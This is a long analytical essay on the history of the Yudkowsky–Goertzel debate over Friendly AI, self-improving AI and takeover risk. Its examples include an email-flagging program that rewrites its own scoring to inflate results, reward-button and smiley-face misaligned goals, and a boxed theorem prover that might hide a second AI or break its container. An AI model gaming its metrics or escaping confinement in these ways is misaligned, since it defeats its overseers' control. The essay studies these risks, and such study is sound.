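He argued first against picturing an AI as a person. Evolution made people selfish and inclined to retaliate when others hurt them. An AI would have no such urges unless its design produced them, so he did not expect it to rebel like a character in a film. The builder's mistakes could still make it dangerous, and he did not think the usual remedies would work. A safeguard that depended on the AI staying fairly stupid or believing something false would eventually fail as the AI improved. He also thought it prudent to assume that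 nobody could restrain the AI by force.

Yudkowsky wanted the AI to understand the purpose behind an instruction. He imagined a planet where political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. In his example, a Friendly traffic controller should aim for fewer accidents and find out which side leads to fewer, rather than inherit either faction's answer. A perfect Friendly AI, he added, would do the right thing even if all its programmers had misunderstood what that was.

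He also considered a harder case, in which somebody asks an AI to solve a mathematical problem, the Riemann Hypothesis, and it turns the Solar System into computing equipment, killing everyone. Yudkowsky replied that this story alarms people because they can see at once that the behaviour is unfriendly. If an AI fully understood the judgement they were using, there might be no need to compromise on the design. But an AI could understand that people would object and still carry on, so the builder also has to make it act on that understanding.

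The safeguards he proposed were meant for an AI that was still imperfect:

- "Injunctions" would be standing rules that held even when the AI's reasoning at a particular moment seemed to justify an exception.
- "Wisdom tournaments" would test its decisions under simulated faults.
- A "flight recorder" would keep a record in hardware of what had happened, as on an aircraft.
- "Singularity-safing" covered precautions to install in advance, in case the program improved much sooner than its builders expected.

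He did not ask builders to stop. The table of contents marks regulation and relinquishment, which meant giving up a dangerous technology altogether, with minus signs. It marks "selective support" with a plus sign. That policy left builders free to carry on and helped some of them more than others. Builders could welcome the document fairly easily, since it called for more design work but let them continue. Goertzel, himself a builder, called it "the most intelligent writing about AI that I've read in many years".

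### What Yudkowsky said changed his mind

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) wrote that in late 2002 he looked back at his 1997 AI proposals and saw what they would have done, if they were coherent enough to do anything. He concluded that the risk he had been willing to take would have killed him, along with six billion other people.

He did not describe how the AI would have done it. He attributed the discovery to a new insight into optimization, the process by which a system searches for whatever best satisfies its goal. He believed that very few possible designs would give people a result they could live with, and that a builder who did not know how to find one would fail. When he tried to explain this to other builders, they asked how he could be sure that they would not succeed by luck. He thought they were using their own ignorance as an argument. His case depends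 on acceptable designs being as rare as he said, which he asserted in the essay without demonstrating. His fuller argument, that trial-and-error methods cannot preserve an AI's goals, belongs to the view he adopted next.

Yudkowsky described two ways in which he might have made his mistake easier to accept. One was to exclaim that he had almost destroyed the world, as a builder once did after being persuaded by him to take Friendly AI seriously. He thought this was too proud, because it would have made him an important figure just when he had learned how far he fell short.

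He could also have said that he had no code and so had never come close to doing any harm. This was true, but his plan would have been fatal if he had carried it out. Only his lack of progress had kept him safe, and he could take no credit for that. Either response would have let him feel that he had dealt with the matter without changing his plans. He decided that he had to stop and say that he did not yet know how to do this.

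He gave two explanations for not having said so in 2001. The first was that he had never really believed the future could be lost. He compared himself to a teenager who knows that car accidents kill people but does not wear a seat belt. He had accepted that nanotechnology might wipe out humanity, but he assumed the Singularity would be too intelligent to go wrong if people survived long enough to reach it.

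The second was status. Yudkowsky wrote that builders and their audiences respected people who had code, and gave some credit to people who said they would write it once they had funding. They also understood researchers who worked on narrow AI because they did not know how to build a general one. But they had no category for someone who intended to build AGI, admitted that he could not do it yet, and was working on the missing part. Saying "I'm not ready to write code" made a person's status drop "like a depleted uranium balloon". Yudkowsky thought he had held back mostly because he had absorbed this attitude.

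Paul Benjamin and David Held sensibly asked Murray for a working program, because outsiders have few other ways to tell a sound theory from an empty one. But this demand also rewards a builder for starting before he knows whether the result will be safe. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay still pressed for code, one of them jokingly, with "show us the code." Another was serious, comparing Yudkowsky to a person who spends his life thinking about the Great American Novel before writing a word, and complaining that a position nobody ever tests can never fail. Yudkowsky gives no good answer to that in the essay, because outsiders can't easily tell careful preparation from inability.

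He also gave up the argument behind the 1999 plan. Builders often told him that if they delayed for safety, a more careless project would beat them, and he admitted that he used to say the same. By 2008 he thought this was beside the point because even the best of several projects could kill everyone.

A commenter whom another reader addressed as Shane Legg disagreed. He expected that working out how to make an AI friendly would take longer than building the first powerful one, so anyone who insisted on solving friendliness first would probably lose the race. He also thought that a person working without a concrete design would miss important things. The other reader answered that there is no reason to finish sooner unless you know that your plan leads to a good outcome. This answer is right if a rushed AI has almost no chance of turning out well, but Legg's point about losing the race still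 counts if its chances are only somewhat worse than those of a careful one.

### How the account compares with what he wrote at the time

Yudkowsky wrote this story about six years after the event, partly to make other builders stop and think. His messages from the period support much of it. In the November 1999 message about seed AI, he wrote that he was certainly not worrying about it "becoming a nemesis of humanity", which fits his later description of his younger self as thinking the Singularity could not go wrong.

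He had given safety some thought, though. In *The Plan to Singularity*, he wanted to give Aicore Two an interim goal system in case it started to improve itself unexpectedly. By Aicore Three, he wanted almost all the precautions that a real AI would need. The 2008 essay leaves out these details but is consistent with them. In it, he wrote that he had claimed to take the risk of a fundamental mistake into account and had then argued for tolerating it.

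His statement that he had spent six years failing to update his beliefs is too harsh if taken literally. In that time he dropped a plan to run the AI across the Internet, because it would attract public opposition. He then dropped the plan for an open-source industry and wrote a nearly book-length work on Friendly AI. Until at least 2001, however, he continued to believe that the work should go ahead.

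Two of the dates are hard to confirm. Yudkowsky condemned a design he had proposed in 1997, but the closest one available to compare with what he described is *Coding a Transhuman AI*, which he first announced in September 1998. Almost the only evidence for when he changed his mind is his own account. A commenter on the 2008 essay quoted a message from 9 December 2002 in which Yudkowsky said he would like to see research organizations try to enhance human intelligence, and offered them his ideas if somebody would provide at least $100 million a year. Since nobody took enough notice to support this, he said, the institute worked on AI while computers kept getting faster. The commenter could not tell whether Yudkowsky wrote this before or after changing his mind, and the message does not make it clear.

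His papers help only a little in dating the change. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002), written for a book that Goertzel was editing with Cassio Pennachin, divided a mind into five levels, from code up to deliberation. It was a theory of how to make a machine intelligent, and he could have written it before or after he changed his mind. By May 2004 he still intended for somebody to build the AI, but the order of work was different. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), the first requirement for Friendly AI was a goal system that stays the same while the program rewrites itself.

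## The view that a theory of safe goals must come before code

By the middle of the 2000s, Yudkowsky was giving builders the opposite of his 1999 advice. He now thought nobody should write an AGI until somebody had a theory of how to keep its goals intact while it improved itself. Yudkowsky (2006) argued for this at length in a draft of "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk". The finished chapter, Yudkowsky (2008), was written for the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He defended parts of the argument again in his debate with Robin Hanson and in comments on LessWrong, where other readers joined in. It has five steps:

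1. A program that improves itself may go from harmless to uncontrollable with little warning.
2. Goals that are good for people are a small target among all possible goals, so a design that does not aim at them will miss.
3. A builder without a theory cannot tell how close his program is to becoming uncontrollable.
4. The skill and hardware needed to build an AGI fall every year.
5. Work that advances AGI without advancing Friendly AI therefore makes things worse.

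The steps depend on one another. For example, if programs improve themselves slowly, a builder can see the effects of a bad goal and correct it, so it matters much less how few goals are safe.

### Ad hoc and precise self-modification

*Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009) proposed that LessWrong readers rebuild EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 that revised its own rules of thumb. In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that this approach led to AGI but not to Friendly AI. EURISKO used ad hoc self-modification, keeping whatever seemed to work, and he wrote that this path, if anyone followed it far enough, "leads to shattered planets". He argued that Friendly AI needs precise self-modification, in which a program changes itself only in ways that a theory shows will preserve its goals. The missing theory would have to describe exactly the intelligence that makes the changes. He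 expected it to resemble probability theory and decision theory (the mathematics of belief and choice), but to be more powerful and more general.

An invented example makes the difference easier to see. A hobbyist writes a program to flag urgent email. Each of its rules gains a point when the owner opens a flagged message within an hour and loses a point when he doesn't. The program copies its high-scoring rules with small changes and deletes the low-scoring ones. After a week, two of the rules have these results:

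| Rule | Messages flagged | Really urgent | Opened within an hour | Score | Opened within a day | Score if a day counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flag messages containing "deadline" | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 | 10 | 10 |
| Flag replies in a conversation the owner is already having | 40 | 1 | 38 | 36 | 40 | 40 |

The second rule scores six times as high as the first, although it found only one urgent message. The owner would have opened the replies anyway. After a few more rounds, most of the surviving rules are variations on the second one.

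Suppose the program can also change how it scores its rules, and keeps any change that raises the total. It tries counting messages that the owner opens within a day. The total rises from 42 to 50, so it keeps the change, and a limit of a week might raise the total further. The program is improving by its own measure, and it can't detect the problem because only the hobbyist has the idea of urgency in mind.

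A precise version would contain a definition of "urgent" and would accept a change only if it could prove that the changed program still looked for messages that fit the definition. The longer time limit would fail that test. Yudkowsky had proposed something similar in 2001. The Alignment Forum's page on *Creating Friendly AI* describes a "cleanly causal" goal system, in which a subgoal is only a belief about what leads to the main goal. A rule would have no points of its own and would be worth keeping only while the program believed that it helped find urgent messages.

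But precision would not correct a bad definition. If the hobbyist had defined "urgent" as "opened within an hour", a precise program would preserve his mistake. In *What I Think, If Not Why* (Yudkowsky, 2008), Yudkowsky predicted that something like this would happen to a carelessly built AGI. It would at first improve itself haphazardly, and its values might drift as it did so. It would then become clever enough to guarantee its later changes, and whatever values it had by then would be fixed forever.

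He wanted a guarantee that would hold through a billion changes in a row, which is much more than ordinary reliability. Suppose each change has a one-in-a-million chance of damaging the goals, independently of the others. The chance that the goals are still intact is about 37 per cent after a million changes and practically zero after a billion.

Yudkowsky modeled such a guarantee on the way engineers check computer chips. A chip may have 155 million transistors, and the manufacturer cannot fix it after selling it. The engineers therefore guide a theorem-proving program through the main steps of a proof that the design is correct, and a simpler program verifies every step. People make mistakes in long proofs, but Yudkowsky pointed out that a machine-checked proof of ten billion steps is as reliable as one of ten. He suggested that an AI might invent its own designs and check them the same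 way.

He did not work this idea out in the chapter, and the comparison has a weakness, since a chip designer can define multiplication exactly but nobody could define exactly what is good for people. Yudkowsky's guarantee would also cover only the AI's internal criterion for choosing actions, not the effects of those actions on the world. One commenter in the EURISKO thread doubted that even this was feasible, because AI programs rely on approximations and probabilities and so could hardly be certain about a change to themselves.

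People often told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible because a powerful AI could rewrite any constraint. He answered that being able to change one's goals is different from wanting to. He would not knowingly swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he currently prefers that people not die. This is a good answer to the claim that an AI would deliberately abandon its goals, but it does not help with accidental changes, which the proofs were meant to address.

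### How suddenly a program could become dangerous

Yudkowsky compared self-improvement with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in a Chicago squash court in 1942. The physicists slowly added layers of uranium and graphite. The reaction died out if each fission caused fewer than one further fission on average, and kept growing on its own if each caused more than one.

He thought self-improvement might have a similar threshold, and that there was a huge difference between an improvement that leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that leads to 1.0006. At 0.9994, one improvement produces a chain of about 1,700 on average before the process stops. A builder could raise the figure to 1.0006 with an ordinary week's work, and the expected chain would then have no limit.

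The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that the figure stays the same and, like Good's argument, leaves open whether the gains would dwindle. A commenter called Tim made a related objection to *What I Think, If Not Why*. He imagined a machine that learns to make loops in code more efficient and applies this to all its own code. The machine would have improved itself in one limited way, with no reason for a chain of further improvements to follow. Tim added that automatic tools had been improving code like this for decades.

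Yudkowsky replied that he had already made that point when he wrote about compilers that optimize themselves. Another reader argued that a machine able to learn Tim's trick would need a general ability to learn, so it would go on to learn other tricks, each faster than it otherwise would have. He compared this to compound interest but admitted that he couldn't prove it and that it might take days or years. His argument assumes a machine that can learn generally, which amateur builders had not managed to make.

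In the EURISKO thread, a commenter called rwallace went further and called strong recursive self-improvement a figment of the imagination. He argued that a program that writes its own successor has to test it, mainly for the ability to write the next successor, which would need testing in turn. Someone replied that the program could test its successor on other hard programming tasks whose solutions were easy to check. This works if skill at those tasks predicts skill at redesigning a mind, which seems plausible but was untested.

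Yudkowsky thought his argument would hold even if the process took two years rather than a week. Hanson pointed out that if other people noticed the AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secret for two years is difficult but not unheard of. Secrecy might be easier for an amateur. One reader doubted that the public would care about a programmer who claimed that "some guys in a basement" were building a superintelligent machine.

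The likely speed of AI self-improvement was still unsettled when Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, proposed that each side state how much further improvement it expected from a given investment and which historical observations would prove it wrong. Until they did, a sudden jump remained a possibility worth preparing for, but neither side could reliably estimate its probability.

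### Why good goals are a small target

To illustrate his earlier warning against picturing an AI as a person, Yudkowsky pointed to old science-fiction magazines that sometimes showed an alien monster carrying off a woman in a torn dress. The artists presumably assumed that a giant insect would find a woman attractive, without considering why it would. Yudkowsky imagined a huge map of possible minds with all of humanity in one tiny circle, and thought two AI designs might have less in common than a person and a petunia.

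Very few possible goals lead to a future that people would want. Yudkowsky similarly argued that if somebody put the atoms of a Toyota Corolla together at random, the universe would be very old before a working car appeared. Anyone who wants to build a car, or a mind with good goals, has to do so deliberately.

In 2004, Yudkowsky gave examples of AIs whose goals narrowly miss what their builders intended. If people press a reward button when an AI pleases them, and the AI's real goal is for the button to be pressed, it might fill the solar system with ever-larger records of its total reward. An AI that learns to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiling faces. He thought it would be much easier to build an AI that wiped out humanity, because a builder would only need to find a few techniques that work, without necessarily understanding why, and combine them into a program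 that improves itself.

A writer on the economics site Econlib replied to Yudkowsky in 2016 that "not automatically nice" was a flimsy reason to worry, since no creature or group is automatically nice. He thought the argument needed the stronger claim that AIs have a non-trivial chance of being dangerously un-nice. He found that claim plausible, but only because governments would build such AIs on purpose, and he did not find this scarier than the un-nice governments that already exist.

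The reply is right that "not automatically nice" is too weak by itself. But a bad government depends on people to work and fight for it, and its members share most of the needs of the people they rule. An AI with unrelated goals might have neither limit.

The fraction of possible goals that are good doesn't determine how likely a builder is to choose a bad one. Very few arrangements of atoms make a working car, but car designers succeed because they don't arrange atoms at random. Builders don't choose goals at random either, and they would presumably fix or abandon a program that kept doing things they disliked. So the argument also depends on the claim that ordinary trial and error is not enough to find good goals.

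Commenters in the EURISKO thread disagreed about how exact the goals had to be. One used the term "Good AI" for any powerful AI that turned out well, whether or not its builder had got everything right, but believed it would be hard to make one that was not also precisely Friendly. Another would not trust an AI without a proof, however well it behaved, because it might be insincere or its goals might become distorted after a few rounds of self-improvement. "We would be stupid to just run it and see," this commenter wrote. Requiring proof is sensible for a machine that nobody can switch off, but hardly any useful software could meet that standard.

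### Whether a builder can tell how close he is

Yudkowsky opened his chapter by claiming that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. He compared careless builders to alchemists, who expected a sequence of chemicals to turn lead into gold but could not have explained why it wouldn't turn gold into lead. A civil engineer, by contrast, can promise that a bridge will carry 30 tons without predicting how every possible structure would behave, because she only needs to choose one she understands and add a safety margin. Yudkowsky thought a builder's ignorance of how to make an AI friendly was not deadly in itself, as long as the builder was aware of it.

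The man who made the EURISKO proposal had tried to read Lenat's papers but could not work out what the program's main loop looked like. He asked whether Yudkowsky really thought an impressive program was a short distance from a disastrous one. Yudkowsky replied that if people kept making such programs slightly more impressive, one of them would eventually be disastrous. He added, "I don't know how long that sequence is."

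Another commenter thought the sequence was clearly long. He cited a 2005 paper from a leading machine-learning conference in which a complicated learning algorithm controlled a simulated monkey in a playroom, a five-by-five grid with a light switch and a bell. He did not expect such a system to take over the world anytime soon. Someone replied that ape and human brains are very similar but differ enormously in what they can achieve, so a team might get a sudden jump in ability by combining existing methods in just the right way.

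The comparison with apes is a reason to doubt that progress will always be smooth, but it doesn't show that the monkey program is dangerous. If the possibility of a lucky combination were enough to make a program dangerous, people would have to fear almost any software. Even without a theory, a builder has some evidence about his program, including what it can't do.

Two further objections in the thread were about whether theory has to come first. One reader mocked ad hoc AI by comparing it to designing an aeroplane by trying different wings and feathers until something flew. Another pointed out that this method had produced working aeroplanes before anyone could design them from pure theory. The Wright brothers had a partial theory, but nobody had a full account of aerodynamics when they flew.

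The history of flight is good evidence that people can build something powerful before they fully understand it. On Yudkowsky's argument, this makes the danger worse, because an ad hoc AGI might work. The history of flight is weaker evidence that people can make such a thing safe the same way. When early aircraft crashed, other builders could study the wreckage and try again, but Yudkowsky feared that an AGI failure would leave nobody to do so.

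A programmer raised the other objection. He knew of no major program that anyone had written in full before first compiling it, and he asked whether developing a Friendly AI wouldn't also require some experience of trying whatever worked. Another commenter suggested that even a modest EURISKO would be useful, because vertebrate brains were otherwise the only example of how intelligence works.

A commenter who had once shared this hope replied that he had changed his mind after studying decision theory and more careful ways of modelling systems. He now found that ad hoc projects gave him only clumsy intuitions, and that he learned more from exact work on toy problems than from a dozen "real projects". One person's experience does not rule out test runs, and Yudkowsky wrote only that testing was not sufficient to guarantee that an AI had the right values.

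His chapter retells a story, which he warned may be apocryphal, about how a successful test can mislead. Researchers trained a program to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs of tanks among trees and 50 of trees alone. It then correctly classified 100 new photographs, but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers' tank photographs all came from cloudy days and their others from sunny ones, so the program had learned to recognize the weather. An AI's behaviour while it is weaker than its programmers may likewise be a poor guide to what it will do once it is stronger.

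The programmer was still right about most test runs. If a prototype cannot redesign itself or act outside the computer, its maker can run it, learn from its mistakes and switch it off. The tank story is a reason to test tank detectors on a sunny day, rather than to stop testing them. It is also a reason to expect that a superhuman AI would face conditions nobody could reproduce beforehand.

### A program that only proves theorems

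One commenter in the EURISKO thread proposed a self-improving AI that might be safe to try. It would work only on mathematics and its own code. If it improved explosively, people would have a superhuman theorem prover, which could help them work out Friendly AI.

Another reader replied with several objections. Other people could adapt the method to less restricted tasks, and would have a strong incentive to do so. The AI might hide a second AI in its output, or damage itself while changing its code. It might also find a fault in the software meant to contain it, because untrusted code is notoriously hard to confine.

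The commenter answered by making the design stricter:

- The AI would output only a proof or refutation of the theorem it had been given.
- After each run, its memory would return to its starting state, so that it could not accumulate information.
- It would run inside a simulated machine whose correctness the builders had formally proved.
- Duplicate hardware would guard against random errors, such as those that cosmic rays cause.

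These limits remove many of the dangers, because a simple checker could reject any output that wasn't a valid proof. Some danger remains because a theorem usually has many valid proofs, and the AI could still choose which one people read. The commenter also had no real answer to the worry that others would copy the method, saying only that the worry applied equally to all work on AI, and even to talking about it.

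He conceded that the system would probably not work at all, and claimed only that builders could make it safe to try. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every self-improving program is equally dangerous. But the safety comes from a formally proved container and a task with an exact standard of success, so the design is closer to Yudkowsky's precise approach than to a typical home project.

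### "Moore's law of mad science"

Moore's law is the observation that computer chips rapidly become more powerful. In his chapter, Yudkowsky added a "Moore's Law of Mad Science", according to which the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

He was joking about the number, but he had a serious mechanism in mind. A builder with more computing power can get by with less understanding, because the computer can search through possibilities that the builder doesn't know how to rule out. Natural selection is the extreme case, since it produced human intelligence through an enormous amount of trial and error without any understanding. More computing power doesn't similarly help a builder choose good goals. Faster computers therefore make it easier to succeed at AGI while failing at Friendly AI, the one combination he called unacceptable.

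Nobody had measured the law's rate, though, and the rate matters a great deal. Taken literally, the law would take 45 years to lower the required IQ by 30 points. Like the Singularity Institute, Yudkowsky thought hardware mattered less than insight, and he doubted that a thousand times more hardware would produce anything like a thousand times more intelligence. This is consistent with his law, but suggests that cheap computers alone would not soon bring AGI within a hobbyist's reach.

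*Why We Need Friendly AI* describes another danger of cheap hardware, a "computing overhang". If the software for general intelligence arrives late, vast amounts of cheap computing power may be ready to run it, and copies of the AI could soon outnumber people. An overhang would make the first AGI more dangerous, whoever wrote it, but no easier for an amateur to write.

Yudkowsky did not expect the first AGI to be easy to build. He thought some groups would make a tremendous effort, and that one would succeed as soon as such an effort could be enough. Such a group sounds more like a large laboratory than a person with a home computer. The law implies amateurs would eventually be able to follow, but by then somebody else would probably have built an AGI, and its goals would matter more than theirs.

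Yudkowsky doubted that governments could control AI as they control enriched uranium, because he thought the raw materials for AI were already everywhere. He would not have argued for limits on the use of supercomputers in AI research, but he said he would make no significant effort to oppose them either. He wrote that people lacked only the knowledge needed to reach the dangerous stage, and that anyone who supplied it carelessly could do harm.

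### Whether AGI work without Friendly AI makes things worse

One commenter in the EURISKO thread stated the conclusion most starkly, writing that since nobody knows how long Friendly AI will take, any progress towards AGI that isn't "matched" by progress towards Friendly AI is a step backwards, even if AGI is still 100 years off. On this view, the two projects are in a race, and advancing AGI alone leaves less time to finish Friendly AI first.

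This would follow if the two kinds of work had nothing in common. If building prototypes also taught people how to design safe goals, the same project could advance both. Yudkowsky gave a technical reason to doubt that prototypes would teach this. Neural networks, which learn from examples, were opaque to the people who used them. Evolutionary programming, which breeds programs by random variation and selection, produced code that usually did what its user asked but might also do something else. He feared that researchers would end up with powerful methods they could not use for Friendly AI without redoing thirty years of work.

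His reasoning also depended on the first AGI being able to improve itself quickly and gain control of the world's future. The first builders to succeed would then have to get its goals right, so he thought one careless project could cancel out the efforts of many careful ones. If no single AI could do so much harm, he thought it might be enough for most AIs to be Friendly.

In the same thread, rwallace thought that spreading this belief was itself dangerous. He argued that civilization would need much better technology to survive, and that building it would require software that helped people cope with complexity. He said a young researcher who might have learned something crucial by rebuilding EURISKO might instead take a job at a computer-games company for fear of blowing up the world.

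A commenter broke this objection into six claims, all of which had to be true for it to hold, and estimated the probability of each. For example, he gave 0.5 to the claim that progress depended on breakthroughs in managing complexity, and 0.01 to the claim that safety worries would discourage the people who would otherwise make those breakthroughs. Multiplying the six estimates gave a probability of about 1 in 50,000.

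The total depends heavily on two or three very low guesses. Multiplying probabilities also weakens Yudkowsky's argument. If its first four premises are independent and each has a probability of 0.8, the chance that all four are true is about 41 per cent. At 0.5 each, it is about 6 per cent. Even 6 per cent would be alarming when the possible result is human extinction, but these figures are only as reliable as the guesses used to calculate them.

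Rwallace did not want builders to ignore safety altogether. If he believed in the danger, he wrote, he would build a series of self-improving AIs, starting with unintelligent ones that had crude safeguards, and use each to develop better safeguards for the next. He thought nobody could build a provably Friendly AI with the tools of 2009. If he was right, requiring the theory first would make builders wait for an unknown length of time.

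The Singularity Institute hoped to shorten the wait by finding the theory and building the AI itself. *Relitigating the Race to Build Friendly AI*, a later retrospective, says the institute dropped this plan mainly because of new evidence about how hard the technical problem was, but argues that people already had good enough reasons to reject it. The difficulty meant that the alternative Yudkowsky offered to builders was much less available than he had hoped, though it didn't make careless AGI work any safer.

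### From a finished AGI to a hobbyist's prototype

The argument is most convincing for a finished AGI that can redesign itself quickly and that nobody can stop. Its builder would have only one chance to get the goals right. Running the program only because it had behaved well in the laboratory would then be reckless, even if its chance of going wrong were well below Yudkowsky's estimate.

Calling a hobbyist's prototype a first step along a dangerous path doesn't help much in deciding which projects to stop. Yudkowsky wrote that EURISKO in particular was not advanced enough to destroy anything, and called it a first step of this kind. A commenter objected that computing was also a first step along that path. When somebody pointed out that EURISKO, like computing, already existed, the commenter suggested worrying about the next step that nobody had taken, which he thought could be a new EURISKO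 or a neural network on a supercomputer.

A more useful question is what the prototype can do. A sudden takeoff is a danger only if a program can change the code that makes it intelligent and those changes make it better at finding further improvements. Mind.Forth did not meet the first condition, because Murray had to write every new version himself. The email program changes its rules and scoring, but this makes it no better at programming. However far its goals drift, the worst result is that its owner misses an urgent message.

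A harmless prototype could still matter because of what people learn from it. Its author might publish a technique that a more capable group could use, which was partly why Yudkowsky was glad that Lenat had never released EURISKO's code. The author might also grow attached to a design that could never be made safe. Yudkowsky insisted that Friendly AI is not a module that a programmer can add at the last moment, so a builder who put off thinking about goals might later have to start again.

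He also noticed that other researchers tended to hear any mention of Friendly AI as a boast that the speaker had a program powerful enough to need it. He thought this was a mistake, because someone would have to work on the problem for years before such a program existed. A hobbyist could therefore have good reason to study safe goals while his own program was still harmless.

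## The view that safety is learned by building

Ben Goertzel agreed with Yudkowsky that an AGI could wipe out humanity, but he did not think builders should wait for a theory of safety before starting work. He expected the theory to come from early AGIs that people could teach, observe and correct. When he set out this view in full in 2010, he had been trying to build an AGI for more than fifteen years.

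### From Webmind to OpenCog

Ben Goertzel's doubts about pure theory go back to his first programmable home computer. In a 2026 debate with Liron Shapira, *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, he said he had tried to write AI programs on an Atari 400 with 16 kilobytes of memory. Code that looked as if it should work did not. He concluded that people do not solve problems the way they think they do, and that nobody understood thinking well enough to copy it.

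Goertzel designed Webmind to run on many computers with no central owner or controller, and the company pursued both AGI and commercial products. Yudkowsky visited in 2000 to suggest that they stop, or at least think hard about safety. The company closed the next year without producing a general mind, so Goertzel still had no early AGI to study.

A later company, Novamente, supplied the code for OpenCog, an open-source AGI project. In *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010), Goertzel recalled that Novamente and the Singularity Institute had jointly provided OpenCog's seed funding in 2008, when the institute also gave him a research title. He described the design in *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 1* (2012), a written exchange with Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director. OpenCog combined several methods, including a component that automatically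 wrote small programs and favoured the simpler ones. Another component, Probabilistic Logic Networks, combined logic with probability to reason about uncertain statements.

Goertzel expected the finished program to be "a sort of idiot savant childlike mind" that people would have to educate. Much of what it valued would depend on its teachers as well as its code, which is partly why he thought nobody could work out its ethics through theory alone. In January 2012 he said the design was "maybe 50% implemented".

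Around 2007, Goertzel gave a talk claiming that human-level AGI was ten years away "if we really, really try". He later told Shapira that humanity did not try, because the people who controlled the money held back until ChatGPT impressed them. This is a fair account of the funding. Goertzel had to spend much of his time on narrow AI projects to pay his mortgage. But because funding was so limited, the missed date is little evidence of whether the design would have worked with more money.

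### The case against the "Scary Idea"

Goertzel wrote the 2010 essay after readers influenced by the institute had filled the comments on his blog. Several hoped that OpenCog would fail so that it would not kill everybody, and one compared going ahead without complete certainty to committing the Holocaust. Goertzel called the belief behind these comments the "Scary Idea", meaning that anyone who makes progress towards advanced AGI without a provably safe design is highly likely to end the human race. He accepted that this could happen but disputed that it was highly likely.

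He said he had at least skimmed everything Yudkowsky had written on the subject and had not found a clear argument for that probability, so he put one together from claims he had often heard.

| Claim | Goertzel's answer |
|---|---|
| A mind picked at random from all possible minds would almost certainly not care about people. | Reasonably plausible, though great intelligence may bring some empathy with it. |
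| Human values are complex and fragile, so an AGI with roughly human values would soon lose them. | Doubtful. Human values already take many forms, have changed over time and seem fairly robust. |
| A hard takeoff is fairly likely once an AGI reaches a certain level, and people could hardly stop it. | Possible, at unknown odds, but very unlikely before an AGI has obviously matched a highly intelligent human. Progress to that point would be somewhat gradual. |
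| A hard takeoff from an AGI without a provably friendly design would very probably end badly for people. | Unknown. It depends on features of the AGI that experiments with early versions will identify. |

His answer about fragile values is the least convincing. Human values have survived much change, but always in people with similar bodies, needs and childhoods. We can't tell from this how well they would survive in a machine that shares none of these and can rewrite itself.

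He had better reasons to doubt that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about the real world rests on assumptions about physics, and physicists revise those. Nobody knows how to define "safety" or "friendliness" as a precise mathematical goal. He also suspected that any mind able to run on affordable hardware would have to be somewhat unpredictable. His own paper design, GOLEM, might keep its original goals through repeated self-modification, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

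Goertzel's point about physics matters less than he suggested, because Yudkowsky wanted a proof only about how the program chooses its actions. Defining the goal is difficult for both of them, and Goertzel's solution was to leave much of it undefined. He thought people understand values mainly through practice and empathy, so an AGI would learn them best by spending time with people.

He proposed to proceed as follows:

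- Build early systems such as artificial toddlers, game characters, scientists' helpers and robot butlers.
- Study how they behave ethically as well as how they think.
- Develop a theory of AGI intelligence and ethics from the results.
- Let humanity decide what to do next. It might build a superhuman AI, pause, or make an "AGI Nanny" to watch over people and stop dangerous technology.

He argued that whatever people decided, they would know much more than they did in 2010. He worried more about "nasty humans" using early AGIs for destruction than about a takeoff. He also thought people would need AGI to survive the other technologies they were developing.

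Goertzel also argued that waiting would let people die, because an AGI could cure diseases. He told those who wanted to hold it back that "you're killing my grandma". Yudkowsky had made much the same argument in 1999, when he counted about 55 million deaths a year. The world had about 7 billion people in 2010. Even if AGI would have prevented every one of those deaths, a year's delay would have saved more lives than it lost if it lowered the risk of extinction by more than about 0.8 percentage points. Goertzel could reasonably doubt that a year of theory would lower the risk that much, but deciding whether to wait requires an estimate of that reduction as well as the number of deaths.

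### What the institute and its readers answered

A LessWrong discussion of the essay soon followed, also titled *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)* (2010). One commenter went further than Goertzel, claiming that intelligence beyond a certain point requires empathy. He argued that an AI that destroyed people would give up the benefits of cooperating with them indefinitely, and that a really intelligent one would not be so short-sighted. Another commenter asked how much empathy he had for a bacterium, implying that a far more intelligent AI might have as little for people.

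The argument then turned to comparative advantage, the principle in economics that a person who is better at everything can still gain by trading with somebody who is worse. Vladimir Nesov replied that the principle covers only the choice between trading with the other party and ignoring them, while a powerful AI could also take their resources. Suppose it gains nothing by ignoring a village, 5 units of output a day by trading with it, and 50 by taking the land and materials for its own machines. Intelligence alone would not lead the AI to spare the village. It would also have to care about the people there or have something to fear from them.

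Another reader thought the danger was already visible in political parties that pursue campaign funds and companies that pursue money without creating anything of value. He asked how people would control something cleverer if they cannot control these. Someone answered that people were still better off than a century earlier. That is a fair point about institutions that fail slowly enough for people to reform them, but it is less reassuring about a machine that might fail too quickly for that.

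These opinions came from readers, but the institute's director, Muehlhauser, also responded in 2012, when Goertzel asked the institute to repudiate the Scary Idea, argue for it rigorously, or admit that it was only an intuition. Muehlhauser wrote that the idea was common at the institute but that "a clear, formal argument for it has never been published", at least to his satisfaction. He said he shared Goertzel's frustration and would write up the arguments for whatever he still believed after working through them.

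Goertzel recalled asking for such an argument in 2010, when the institute's Anna Salamon guest-lectured in a class he and his father taught at Rutgers University. By his account, she said that a superhuman AGI built without an explicit theory of friendliness would almost certainly destroy humanity, because a mind picked at random would almost never be friendly. He answered that nobody planned to build a random mind. He wanted to give an AGI goals that looked friendly and a roughly human-like structure, then raise it with care. She then fell back on the claim that any real risk of extinction called for great caution.

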